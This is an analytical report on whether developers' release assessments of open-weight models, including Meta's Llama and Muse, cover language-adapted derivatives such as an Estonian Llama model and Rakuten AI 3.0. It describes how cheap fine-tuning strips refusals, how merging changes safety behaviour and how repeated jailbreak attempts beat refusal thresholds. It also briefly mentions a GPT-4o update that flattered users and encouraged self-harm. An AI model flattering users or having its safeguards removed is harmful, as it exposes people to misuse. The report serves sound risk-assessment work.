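# Whether Release Assessments of Open-Weight Models Cover Their Language-Adapted Derivatives

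## What a release assessment would have to show about adapted models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers or train it further without asking the developer. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

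Before publishing a model's weights, a developer may carry out a release assessment, which is the testing and judgment it uses to decide whether to publish them. The main worry is hazardous capability, meaning knowledge or skill that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Other organisations (adapters) then retrain the published model (the base), for instance to make it fluent in Estonian, Japanese or Arabic, and release the result (a derivative) under a new name. The adapter can rely on the developer's tests if their results still hold for the derivative. Otherwise, someone has to test again to find out how dangerous the derivative is.

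### Why a release is final

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can post them elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

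*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The release assessment is therefore the developer's last chance to withhold the model, and ideally it would cover whatever other people will do with the weights afterwards.

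### What a model can do and what it will agree to do

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may well have the knowledge to do so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models, as released, typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%, while scores on a test of related knowledge barely changed.

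Removing a model's refusals costs little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat using less than $200 of computing.

An assessor can measure capabilities that a model's refusals hide by testing a helpful-only variant, a version of the model that complies with every request. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without refusals, because the two can lead to different decisions. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, a company might safely offer it through its own servers, where users can't access the weights. Publishing the weights would be unsafe, because anyone who downloaded them could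 train the refusals away.

### What adapters do, and why they start from someone else's model

Language adaptation is further training that makes a base model better in a particular language. It usually begins with continued pretraining, which extends the base's next-word training to a large body of raw text in the new language. Instruction tuning follows, in which the model learns from sample requests and answers to behave as an assistant. ThaiLLM-8B, for example, is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base trained on a further 64 billion tokens (word fragments) of Thai, and it could not follow instructions until *Typhoon-S* (2026) trained it to. Countries and companies adapt existing models partly because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a government that adapts an open base keeps full control of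 the adapted weights and can build in local knowledge and norms, and that commercial models often do poorly in minority languages. The choice of base can also be practical. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 for Slovene because it already did better in that language than other multilingual models, several of which were also too large to run on local machines.

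### Three ways a derivative can be riskier than its base

**Lost refusals.** Adaptation can weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this as an accident risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Beijing-linked safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They say that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) can erode a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless and in common use. According to Özcan and colleagues, standard evaluations often fail to flag the damage. An adapter who starts from a version without instruction tuning, as the ThaiLLM project did, has to supply the refusals because there is little or no assistant behaviour to inherit.

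Language adaptation could give a model new hazardous capabilities. Models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and continued pretraining extends that process. A national corpus of many billions of words might include technical literature that the base model never saw, or that its developer deliberately filtered out. It is unclear how likely this is to matter. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a model can learn dangerous skills from innocuous text, and how much data that would take. Adaptation can also weaken existing hazardous capabilities, because models tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a model that adds Welsh to an open base, describes a method meant to limit this forgetting.

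A derivative that contains no new hazardous facts may still make the old ones accessible to people whom the base model served badly. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning in Wolof raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for understanding the language from 0.12 to 0.26 and its score for writing it from 0.06 to 0.26, on scales from 0 to 1. Its coding score fell from 0.80 to 0.30. These scores are for ordinary tasks, and people can already use translation programs to get around the language barrier, so the added danger is probably modest for most languages, though not zero.

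### The coverage test

An assessor cannot test derivatives that do not exist yet, but it can train the base model to be as capable as it can make it and measure the result. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss and called it malicious fine-tuning, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* defines as fine-tuning a model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous domain. Tse and colleagues generalize this idea. They argue that an assessor of open weights should judge the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning, and that full release should go ahead only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the base and its likely modifications.

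Applied to a single derivative, that reasoning gives a test with two conditions. A base assessment covers a derivative if

- the derivative's hazardous capability, measured without refusals, is no higher than the highest level the assessor reached by fine-tuning the base, and
- that highest level lies below the risk threshold, the point at which the developer's policy requires safeguards or forbids release. (Meta, among others, has published a framework with such thresholds.)

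To cover an adapted derivative, a release assessment would have to show that the derivative's capability is no higher than the maximum the assessor found, and that this maximum is below the threshold. An assessment that the base model passed only because it refused requests therefore does not cover a derivative that no longer refuses them.

Here is an invented example. A developer scores hazardous capability in biology from 0 to 100, and every figure in the table is fictitious.

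| Invented measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold (T) | 60 |
| Base with its refusals | 5 |
| Base without refusals | 40 |
| Base after the assessor's training in biology (M) | 50 |
| Derivative A, without refusals | 38 |
| Derivative B, without refusals | 63 |

The assessment covers derivative A because A's score of 38 is below the 50 scored by the assessor's fine-tuned version of the base, and 50 is below the threshold of 60. This holds even if A has lost every refusal it inherited, because the assessor's version was more capable and just as compliant. A scores slightly below the base's 40, which is consistent with some forgetting. Derivative B falls outside the assessment and exceeds the threshold, perhaps because its adapter's corpus contained material that the assessor's training set lacked.

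A derivative at 55 would be under the threshold, but the assessment wouldn't cover it, because the assessor never got the base model above 50 and has no evidence about models that go further. Someone would need to gather new evidence about that derivative, though it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. If the assessor's own training had taken the base model to 65, the assessment wouldn't cover any derivative, including A, and the developer would have had good reason not to release the weights.

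An adapter who has properly measured D doesn't need this test, because they can compare D with the threshold directly, without considering the base. The test is mostly useful for showing what an argument without full measurement would have to establish. If the assessor trained the base intensively on biology and the adapter trained it on newspapers and parliamentary records, D ≤ M is a reasonable assumption, and a small check might be enough to support it. The assumption is much less safe if the adapter's corpus includes a large scientific library.

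M also depends on the assessor's effort. Bowen and colleagues stress that capability tests give only a lower bound, because better prompting, tools or training might have brought out more. An assessor who makes little effort will therefore report a low M. A low M makes the release easier to approve and shrinks the set of derivatives the assessment can cover.

The test captures wider usability less well than the other two risks. If derivative A rose from 5 to 30 in Wolof and stayed at 38 in English, its highest score would still be 38 and the assessment would still cover it, although more people could now use its capabilities. Assessors should account for these additional users when they set the threshold. Tse and colleagues do something similar when they treat the range of people able to exploit a model as separate from its capability and consider both in deciding where the threshold should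 be.

### If the assessor had measured only the 5

Suppose now that the assessor had tested the base only as released and recorded a score of 5. That is 55 points below the threshold, but refusals account for 35 of those points, and the assessor has no way of knowing this. The assessment therefore no longer covers derivative A, which has lost its refusals. Derivative A still scores 38, which is under the threshold, but the assessor no longer has evidence of that. With only the score of 5, the assessor could not tell derivative A from derivative B, or this base from another that would score 90 once it stopped refusing.

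A stricter threshold wouldn't fix the assessment. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own servers, which is sensible when the score reflects what the model knows. But refusals can keep the score low however much the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues saw this in the Llama 3 family. The larger models knew more about biological weapons, but with safeguards on, most of them scored about as low as the small ones on a combined measure of knowledge and willingness to answer.

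If the assessor also measured the helpful-only variant, which scores 40, M would be 40 and the assessment would again cover derivative A at 38. It would not cover a derivative at 45, which the full assessment covers because its M is 50. Testing a helpful-only variant therefore accounts for lost refusals, but the assessor also needs the extra training in biology to leave room for knowledge that an adapter might add.

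Few developers have published an assessment of this kind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. One family met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment requires testing after malicious fine-tuning, but that such testing is uncommon.

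## An Estonian model built on Llama 3.1, from base to release

Estonian has only about 1.1 million speakers, and models trained mostly on English text tend to handle it badly. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by retraining Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta published in July 2024. Research groups at the University of Tartu and Tallinn University of Technology did the work with funding from Estonia's education ministry, and anyone can download the resulting model. The paper, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised in August, describes the pipeline in enough detail to see where refusals and new knowledge could have entered the model.

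### Starting before Meta's chat training

Meta published Llama 3.1 8B as a pretrained model, trained only to predict the next word, and an Instruct model, trained further to answer requests and decline harmful ones. The Estonian team started from the pretrained model, which had not had Meta's refusal training.

The team also adapted Apertus 8B, a Swiss model trained on far more languages than Llama, in the same way. Apertus was initially better at Estonian, but Llama overtook it after adaptation, and human raters preferred the Llama-based model.

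### Continued pretraining: 35.7 billion tokens, a quarter of them Estonian

The team then trained the model on 35.7 billion tokens of text in a single pass. The model card published with the weights, TartuNLP's *Llama 3.1 EstLLM 8B 1125 Instruct*, gives the data mixture.

| Source | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath4-Plus | Web pages about mathematics | 9.5 | 27% |
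| Estonian National Corpus | Estonian web pages, literature, academic writing and other texts | 8.6 | 24% |
| General Instruction-Augmented Corpora | General text with questions and answers added | 7.4 | 21% |
| Cosmopedia v2 | Synthetic textbook-style articles | 6.9 | 19% |
| Python-Edu | Educational Python code | 3.3 | 9% |

Before that, the Estonian team ran a warm-up phase on about 12 billion tokens of similar text, bringing the total to 47.9 billion. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the team added about 0.3%. This proportion matters for the EU's compute rule on modified models.

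The training mixture includes English text, mathematics and code mainly to stop the model from forgetting what it already knew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) found that leaving English out did not make a model worse at predicting text, but did make it lose, early in training, its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This later hurt its performance in the new language. The Estonian team's evidence is weaker. Their human raters had no significant overall preference between the model trained on the full mixture and one trained only on Estonian, though the full mixture did help with following a series of instructions.

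It seems unlikely that 8.6 billion tokens of general Estonian text contain much hazardous knowledge that Meta's 15 trillion training tokens lacked. The mixture has no dedicated biomedical or chemistry source, though the Estonian corpus includes some academic writing and the textbook-style articles probably cover some science. The team cleaned the Estonian corpus by removing markup, low-quality pages, duplicates and text in other languages. None of these filters screens for hazardous subject matter, so a dangerous passage in an academic text could have stayed in.

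The test scores are consistent with this. After one pass through the data, the model's average on Estonian multiple-choice tests had risen from 54.0% to 69.5%, while its English average had fallen from 76.9% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU-Redux, an English multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 64.9% to 62.7%. That exam is the paper's closest measure of scientific knowledge, and the drop suggests mild forgetting, but an average over so many subjects could hide a gain in one of them.

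### Instruction tuning and preference tuning

The team then fine-tuned the model on 766,000 pairs of requests and answers, about 80% of them in English. Of these, 556,000 came from Tülu 3, a public collection. The Estonian material included 46,000 questions about Estonian usage that people had sent to a language advice service, with answers by professional linguists.

Most of the refusals the model learned here must have come from the English data. Dorkin and colleagues say that data covers "safety-related behaviors" as well as reasoning, mathematics and coding. They break the mixture down by source and language rather than by topic, so it is unclear how many examples contain a refusal.

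The team then tuned the model with direct preference optimization, which takes two answers to the same request and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. The answers came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgments about which answer is more helpful. The team used it only in English because translating the pairs had brought no observable benefit for Poro 2, a Finnish model. Poro 2 is closely related to the Estonian model, since its developers also started from pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, according to AMD's *Continued Pretraining*. But a result about preference pairs in general doesn't establish that a model that learns to refuse in English will also refuse in Estonian.

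The two kinds of tuning together took 266 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 10,592 for continued pretraining. Tuning, which does the most to shape refusals, therefore used about 2.5% of the computing time.

### Adding back half of Meta's chat training

The result was a working prototype, which TartuNLP's *llama-estllm-prototype-0825* presents as a baseline for later versions. It was better than Meta's Instruct version in Estonian but worse at following instructions in English. To repair this, the team merged in part of Meta's own chat training:

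merged model = Estonian prototype + 0.5 × (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct − Llama 3.1 8B pretrained)

The subtraction works weight by weight, and the difference, called a chat vector, is everything that Meta's chat training changed. The team added half of this vector to the prototype, leaving out the embedding layer, which converts tokens into numbers. They chose half because it gave the best results in their evaluations. Adding the vector needs no further training.

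All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Prototype | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in Estonian | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Estonian grammar | 65.7 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| Estonian trivia | 28.9 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| Following instructions in English | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics in English (GSM8K) | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| Academic subjects in English (MMLU-Redux) | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
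| Avoiding common falsehoods in English (TruthfulQA) | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

The merge improved the model's Estonian even though Meta's Instruct version is poor at Estonian, and Dorkin and colleagues are not sure why. In a blind comparison, 74 Estonian-speaking students rated the merged model's answers better than the unmerged model's in every category. On a public site where visitors compare anonymous models in Estonian, the merged model tied for first among open models with much larger ones such as DeepSeek-V3, but it had only 110 votes and a wide margin of error.

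These gains probably add little for anyone who wants to misuse a model in Estonian, because better options already existed. TartuNLP reports that Google's Gemma 3 12B, which is slightly larger, scores 75.6 on following Estonian instructions.

The merge fully restored instruction following in English, but the TruthfulQA score, which had fallen by about 16 points, did not recover. Recovery on one kind of behaviour is therefore weak evidence about another, and the improved instruction following doesn't show whether the refusals Meta trained into Llama 3.1 also came back.

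### Where the Estonian model's refusals come from

Before the merge, the model's refusals came only from the training data the Estonian team had chosen. Some may have come indirectly from other developers' models, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote 300,000 conversations in the warm-up text and Gemma 3 27B wrote some of the Estonian answers used in instruction tuning. The merge then added half of the weight changes from Meta's chat training, which included refusal training. This does not necessarily give the model half of the refusals, and the only way to find out how often it refuses is to test it with harmful requests.

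An adapter who starts from an Instruct version, by contrast, inherits the developer's refusals and has to avoid damaging them. If the developer has published refusal rates, the adapter can use them as a baseline and repeat the tests after adaptation to see what has changed. Meta's refusal rates would not give the Estonian team this baseline, because they would describe a model the team had not started from.

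Starting from an Instruct version is not necessarily safer than starting from a pretrained one, because developers who assume that the model's refusals survived further training may not check. With a pretrained version, developers at least know that the model still has to be trained to refuse, and they can do this in the new language from the beginning.

The choice of version matters much less for hazardous knowledge, because both versions of Llama 3.1 8B share their pretraining. If Meta had measured the most that either version could do without refusals, the result would help in judging the Estonian model.

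### Which safety tests the team reported

Dorkin and colleagues write that they did no dedicated safety training or safety evaluation in Estonian. They add that merging may transfer some safety behaviour, but that nobody should assume the model has inherited the safety properties of the original. TartuNLP also warns of possible "unexpected side effects" from merging. No evaluation of hazardous capability is reported in any language.

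The team don't rely on Meta's risk assessment either. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper for its account of the training data, but not for the safety testing it describes.

This is probably a reasonable use of a small team's time. By the standards of 2026, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak, and nothing in the training data suggests a large gain in hazardous knowledge. For the coverage test, the Estonian model is plausibly no more capable than a version of Llama 3.1 8B that a determined assessor had trained to be dangerous. But this inference rests on the base model and the training data, since nobody has reported measuring the Estonian model itself. It also depends on an assessor having found out how dangerous the base model could become, which was Meta's job.

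Featherless' *Llama-3.1-EstLLM-70B-Instruct-0826* (2026) describes a successor, published in August 2026, that the same groups built by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1 70B on about 60 billion tokens. Dombrowski and colleagues found more knowledge of biological weapons in larger Llama 3 models, so a small team's reasons for not testing for it are less convincing at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

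### A much larger case: Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, released a far larger adapted model, Rakuten AI 3.0, in the same month as the Estonian paper. It has about 700 billion parameters, and its licence lets anyone download and modify it. According to Rakuten (2026), GENIAC, a government programme that supports Japanese AI development, paid part of the training cost.

Rakuten's announcements do not name the base model. When it first presented the model, Rakuten (2025) referred only to "the best models from the open source community". The base appears to be DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model card (Rakuten, 2026) lists 671 billion total parameters, with 37 billion active per token, and both figures match DeepSeek-V3. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the model's configuration file was labeled "deepseek_v3". KOCPC, a Taiwanese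 technology site, reported that Rakuten later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

Rakuten may have started from a model that was already trained to chat. *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, Local-Novel-LLM-project's model card for a community derivative, treats DeepSeek-V3-0324 as that starting point, though Rakuten has not confirmed this. If the card is right, Rakuten's model inherited DeepSeek's refusals before Rakuten trained it further. The community group subtracted the weights of DeepSeek-V3-0324 from those of Rakuten's model and added the difference to DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model. The Estonian team used the same kind of arithmetic. The result is another derivative for which an assessment of the original DeepSeek-V3 might not hold.

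Here again, the published results include none on hazardous capability. Rakuten tested the model on conversation in Japanese, where it scored 8.88 out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.67. At release, Rakuten added tests of Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning, competition mathematics and instruction following. In the model card, Rakuten warns that the model may produce "unsafe outputs" and asks anyone deploying it to add appropriate safeguards.

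Rakuten may have done more in private. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which predates the model by almost a year, says that a specialist department runs "general security and safety-related tests" on the company's models and systems. It also says that Rakuten removes harmful content from training data and uses guardrails to filter the inputs and outputs of its AI systems. Guardrails of this kind cover Rakuten's own services but not the downloaded weights. The report does not mention testing for biological, chemical or cyber-weapon capability.

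In October 2025 Rakuten told a Japanese government panel that it shared other companies' concerns about hidden risks from foundation models. It said it hoped the government's planned AI security guidelines would help reduce the risks developers take on when building on open-source models.

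## Meta's framework and its open releases

The Estonian team's reasons for not testing depended on Meta having found out how dangerous Llama 3.1 could become in other people's hands. Meta had not published a framework for catastrophic risk when it released that model in July 2024. It published its first, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026.

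Version 2 covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. For each, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are ways a model could help cause a catastrophe. In one, a small group with little expertise acquires the skills to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Meta tests whether a model could contribute to any of these scenarios and assigns the model a risk level.

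### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

The definitions in this table come from version 2. The last two columns show how Meta changed the action attached to each level.

| Risk level | When a model reaches it | Action in 2025 | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
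| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and nothing can mitigate that risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

A model "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor, and "uniquely enables" one if it is essential. The 2025 version mainly used "uniquely enable", which is harder to meet, so more models should now count as high risk. However, a high rating previously meant that Meta should not release the model. Meta can now deploy such a model once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

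That rule is sensible for a model on Meta's own servers, but Meta also counts publishing weights as deployment. Whether version 2 is looser than the previous version for open weights depends on which safeguards Meta accepts as sufficient for them.

Meta also changed which models the framework covers. It now applies to "Frontier AI", a highly capable general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment and that meets one of two criteria. The first is a training compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The second is that the model is likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, or at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged could contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.

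Small models, the ones that small teams can afford to adapt, fall far below the computing criterion. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The Estonian team's continued pretraining added about 2.3 × 10^21. A new 8B model would probably not count as Frontier AI on capability either, so Meta could publish it without following the framework.

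Meta may have changed its framework again since. In August 2026 it was still citing the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Two months later, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it said that it had evaluated the model under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta doesn't explain in the announcement how this framework differs from version 2, including for open weights. Version 2 is a useful guide to Meta's approach, but it may not be the exact standard that this model had to meet.

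### What Meta promises to test before it publishes weights

Meta typically tests a model before adding safety measures and sets the risk level from that result, so refusals don't lower it. If Meta is considering publishing the model's weights, it also promises "domain-specific capability training to attempt to upper bound the capabilities of the model". This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and it would produce M in the coverage test, the highest level an assessor reached by fine-tuning the base. Meta also promises to judge its safeguards against the people who could realistically attack them. For a hosted model these are users trying to get around refusals with prompts, and for open weights they include people who can continue the training.

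If Meta does this well, its assessment should cover most language-adapted derivatives. But Meta sets no minimum amount of training or data for this work, so M could come from a few hours of fine-tuning or from months of it. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report on each Frontier AI release, with details of the elicitation and the time and resources spent, although it may redact trade secrets. An adapter could use those details to judge how much room M leaves. Meta also says it may consider what misuse would cost, including access to computing. A cost that deters a criminal group may not deter an adapter with a government grant, and it will probably fall while the weights remain in circulation.

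The cyber tests are the most concrete, and start with simple challenges such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each challenge, and if it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Meta provisionally rates a model that does better as high risk, and won't deploy it until the model has tried harder tasks, such as getting through a company network with standard defences without setting off an alarm. For a model with open weights, Meta also assesses capability after fine-tuning.

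Someone adapting the model could repeat part of this. Meta mentions Cybench, a public collection of such challenges, as one possible source of the simple tasks. A score well below 75% would be decent evidence that the derivative belonged in the same category as its base.

No such figure exists for chemical and biological capability. Where possible, Meta compares the model with human experts and looks for performance that would remove an obstacle facing an attacker, but it doesn't publish the scores at which it would call a model high risk. The coverage test needs both M and a threshold, so in biology an outside adapter would have to trust Meta about the threshold even if Meta published M.

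### Whose modifications the framework covers

In a short clause of version 2, Meta presumes that a model keeps its existing risk rating after "non-material" modifications, even if they increase its capabilities in the risk areas. The safeguards on the modified model must be at least as strong as before. These modifications can include fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools, and adding scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through long tasks.

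Read with the rest of the framework, the clause fairly clearly refers to Meta's own changes to its own models. The framework defines frontier AI as a model that Meta is developing, and an outside adapter has no way to keep a derivative "subject to" safeguards that Meta runs on its servers. Because the clause doesn't specify who makes the modification, someone reading it alone could conclude that the Estonian team's model had inherited a rating from Llama.

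The clause also refers to a list of releases that require a new preparedness report, and this list is about Meta's models too. It includes:

- a new Frontier AI model pretrained from scratch
- a significant update to a released model that uses substantially more computing than the last version with a report, or that crosses a risk threshold
- a released model with significant changes that materially increase its capabilities in the risk areas, for example through new tools or the ability to process images or speech

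Meta can publish a report at other times if it thinks one is appropriate.

The framework therefore neither requires outside adapters to test their derivatives nor assures them that those derivatives are safe. It addresses their models only indirectly, because Meta has to consider what people might do with the weights before it publishes them. Meta focuses on attackers, who are the right group for a worst-case test, but it may assume they have a modest budget and a narrow goal. An adapter on Rakuten's scale could add far more new material than an assessor's fine-tuning did, even with no interest in weapons.

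Meta promises to update a preparedness report promptly when circumstances change enough to alter its earlier judgment, and gives a major incident involving the model as an example. If researchers showed after release that a derivative was much more dangerous than Meta had expected, that would plausibly qualify. The update would warn other adapters but wouldn't withdraw the weights.

### What "non-material" leaves open

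An adapter who borrowed Meta's rule anyway, as a reasonable default for deciding when to test again, would need to know what makes a modification material, and Meta doesn't define "material".

One option is to judge whether an adaptation is material by the amount of training. This is easy to check, since adapters know how much computing they used, and EU law takes a similar approach to modified models. The Estonian adaptation used about 0.3% as many tokens as Llama's original training, so by this measure it looks clearly non-material. But a little training is enough to remove a model's refusals, and a small collection of specialist documents might teach it more about weapons than billions of words of news.

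The other option is to judge a modification by its effect on hazardous capability. This effect is what matters, but using it makes the presumption circular, because the adapter has to measure the effect to learn whether they need to measure it. Version 2 seems to mix the two approaches. Its list of releases mentions computing in one place and capability in another, and the clause itself covers modifications that increase hazardous capability but are still non-material. Some increase is therefore acceptable, but Meta gives no figure.

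The acceptable increase should depend on how close the base model is to the threshold. On the invented scale used earlier, where the threshold is 60, a gain of 4 points makes no practical difference to a model at 30, but it takes a model at 57 to 61. Under the presumption, the second model would inherit a rating of moderate or lower when its actual risk was high. Meta's list requires a new report when a model crosses a threshold, but someone would have to run the test to find that out, and the presumption is meant to make the test unnecessary.

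Small changes can also add up. For compute, Meta compares each update with the last version that had a preparedness report, so minor updates will eventually count together as a substantial one. It specifies no such baseline for capability. The problem is worse among outside adapters, who often build on one another's work. The community group that combined Rakuten's changes with DeepSeek-R1 produced a model several steps removed from anything its original developer had tested, and each change might have looked minor to the people who made it.

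Meta's examples of significant changes include new tools and new kinds of input, but not new languages. The examples aren't exhaustive, and the omission may not matter much for Meta's own products, since a large model usually handles many languages from the start. But for developers adapting a model to another language, the examples leave out the change they are making, which can bring the model new users much as adding speech input can.

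The clause also does little to address lost refusals. It covers modifications that increase capability and requires only that the safeguards remain at least as good. When Meta fine-tunes its own model, it can check the safeguards and repair them. An adapter who follows the same rule would have to test refusals after every round of training, in both the new language and English. This would be useful and take much less work than repeating the whole assessment.

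### An 80% refusal rate on a model anyone can retrain

If a model's chemical and biological risk is high before safeguards, Meta needs evidence that the safeguards work. Meta's example uses BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse to share information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks designed to get around refusals.

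These numbers are not demanding, even for a hosted model. They allow a fifth of plain requests to get through, and three-fifths of those made with a successful attack method. If each attempt had a 60% chance of success and attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but a determined user can vary the wording. The numbers are more tolerable for a hosted model because the company can add filters, limit how many requests a user makes, watch for abuse and close accounts.

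Someone who downloads the weights faces none of these obstacles. They can make unlimited attempts without anyone noticing, or train the refusals away. Dombrowski and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 without safeguards and found that they refused as few as 5% of dangerous requests, far below 40%, though on a different test from BioTIER.

A higher refusal rate wouldn't solve this, because safety training leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place. The BioTIER score describes the model as Meta publishes it and doesn't indicate how a derivative would behave.

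Whether Meta's framework allows a high-risk model to be published based on its refusals depends on which attacks count as typical. Meta says that for open weights it will consider adversaries who continue the training. If typical attacks include fine-tuning, the model would have to keep refusing 40% of the time after someone had tried to train it not to, and judging by the Llama results, very few models would. If they include only clever prompts, a high-risk model could pass and then be made dangerous by a day of fine-tuning.

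In Meta's defence, the BioTIER figures are only an illustration, and Meta says it may raise them where the form of deployment increases the risk. A careful assessor who applied the whole of version 2 would probably conclude that refusals can't bring an open-weight model down from high to moderate. But Meta doesn't say this, and its section on chemical and biological risks gives only refusals and systems that block harmful outputs as examples of safeguards. It doesn't mention leaving dangerous material out of pretraining, which would give a fine-tuner less to recover.

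For open weights, the safer way to meet the framework's requirements is therefore to show that the model's risk stays moderate or lower even after Meta has trained it to be dangerous. That result doesn't depend on any safeguard staying in place. Refusals would still be useful because they deter casual misuse of the original model and of unmodified copies hosted by other companies.

### From Llama 3.1 to Muse Glimmer

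Meta's earlier open releases came with less detailed assessments. Its 2024 Llama 3 paper describes two uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. In one, 62 internal volunteers attempted hacking challenges with and without Llama 3.1 405B. In the other, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Neither study found that the model helped significantly. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta reported that the models would not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, and described expert-designed chemical and biological tests without giving scores.

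The Llama 3 studies provide some reassurance about the Estonian model, since its base is about a fiftieth of the size of the model in the hacking study. If the larger model gave attackers little help, a much smaller one from the same family, further trained in Estonian, probably doesn't either. But the Llama 3 paper describes no test in which Meta first trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, so there is no worst-case baseline, M, to compare the derivative with.

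In 2026 Meta moved to a new family of models called Muse. It is keeping the strongest of these, Muse Wonder, proprietary for reasons of security and performance, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. When Meta assessed Muse Wonder under its revised framework, it could not rule out that the model without safeguards had reached the high level for chemical and biological misuse, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and deployed the model. Because this lower rating depends on the safeguards, it wouldn't carry over to published weights.

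Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, is much more attractive to adapters. It is small enough to run on a good home computer, Meta trained it on text in more than 100 languages, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use. According to Meta's model card, reposted in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, the model does not count as Frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the larger model it came from. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its risk moderate or lower in all three areas.

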